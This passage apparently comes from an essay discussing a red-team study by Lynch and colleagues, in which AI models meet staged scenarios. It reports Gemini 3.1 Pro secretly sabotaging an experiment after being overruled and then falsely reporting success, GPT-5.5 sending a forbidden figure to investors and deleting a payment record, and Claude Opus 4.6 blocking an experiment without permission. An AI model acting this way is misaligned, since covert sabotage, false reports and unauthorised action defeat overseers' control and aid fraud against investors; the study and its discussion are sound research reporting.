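In one scenario, a research team plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is running the experiment, has objected and been overruled. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini replaced a crucial file with zeros so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining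 ten never did in 200 runs.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy up his files. In the main example, the model sent investors a figure that the lawyer had told the founder not to send, then deleted a line recording a $35,000 payment to him. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.

These results don't show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rank the models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test.

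Fiction about evil computers is a poor explanation for the fraud, since GPT-5.5 behaved like a clerk who goes along with a dishonest employer. Wiener's warnings about the machine's owners fit it better than *The Terminator* does. The sabotage is closer to the old plots, but Gemini was protecting another model from what it considered mistreatment, and several other models objected to the same experiment openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team what it had done, which is far better than secret sabotage. But a story about an admirable AI might well end with it refusing to let people do something wrong, and a model that learned that lesson thoroughly would sometimes overrule people, as Asimov's Machines do.
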